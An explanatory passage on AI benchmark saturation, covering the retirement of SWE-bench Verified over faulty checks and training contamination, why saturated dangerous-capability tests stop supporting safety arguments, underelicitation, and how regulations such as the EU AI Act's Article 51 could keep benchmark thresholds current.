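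### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software bugs from public projects. A model's repair counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the test had lost its value. Many of the checks it audited rejected correct repairs, and models had seen some of the problems in training. Akhtar and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the projects behind the test rather than general coding ability.

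The two faults make each other worse. Suppose a check accepts a repair only if it uses a particular function name that the task description never mentions. A capable programmer would probably fail, but a model that has memorized the original repair would use the right name and pass. On such tasks, a higher score suggests that the model has seen the repair before. The best models can all solve many of the sound tasks, so differences between their scores may depend mostly on which models have memorized the faulty ones.

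Epoch AI could repair FrontierMath and keep using it because most of the problems had remained private. Repairing the checks in SWE-bench Verified would make the scoring fairer, but it would not remove the public bugs and their solutions from training data. Replacing the bugs but not the checks would leave the scoring problem. When a test needs both new tasks and new scoring, little of the old test is left to preserve, so retiring it is the clearer choice.

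### When a safety test saturates

If a test of mathematics or coding saturates, users lose a way to compare products. Saturation is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, because developers use these tests to argue that a model cannot do something harmful. For example, a model that fails to break into a simple practice network is unlikely to break into a well-defended one.

This argument stops working when every model passes. Suppose 99 per cent of models that could carry out a real attack pass the test, and only 5 per cent of those that could not. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about 20, and a failure is strong evidence that it is not. If models improve until 95 per cent of the harmless ones also pass, a pass hardly changes the odds. Since a real attack may be much harder than the test, a pass does not show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot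 rule the danger out.

Refreshing such a test does not help, because models will pass new tasks of the same difficulty too. The developer needs harder tasks or another kind of evidence, such as an experiment comparing what people can do with and without the model. Until it has that evidence, the cautious choice is to assume that the model has the capability and add safeguards.

Low scores can also mislead. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns of "underelicitation", where poor settings or restrictive tools hide what a model can do. On Project Euler, raising the limit on code runs doubled one model's score. In a safety test, underestimating a model in this way could lead a developer to release a dangerous one.

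Faulty items can have the same effect. They may have held the ceiling on the original FrontierMath near 60 per cent. If they did the same on a safety test, and a policy required extra safeguards above 70 per cent, no model could trigger those safeguards by solving the tasks correctly. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation on a test with known flaws the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about a capability is settled.

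They also warn that fixed lists of benchmarks in regulation can go out of date faster than officials can update them. In September 2024, for example, a rule for "models that score above 90 per cent on the AIME" would have covered no model answering each problem once. By April 2026, it would have covered at least 27 models, including some of the cheapest. A rule meant for a few exceptional systems would have applied to much of the market without anyone deciding to widen it.

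Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. It doesn't name particular tests, and it lets the European Commission update the benchmarks as technology changes. This design is sensible, but it works only if the Commission notices when a test has saturated and acts quickly.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that evaluators report uncertainty and how closely the top scores cluster, and they suggest a live index to monitor saturation. Regulators also need some stability, because developers cannot plan for a threshold that changes with every new test. A rule could allow for both up-to-date tests and stability by defining the capability of concern and the standard of evidence, and leaving the choice of test to an independent body. The standard might require that the test can still distinguish models with the capability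 from models without it, and that outside experts have checked its answers. The body could then replace a saturated test without a change in the law, and developers would not choose the tests that determine whether they may release their models.
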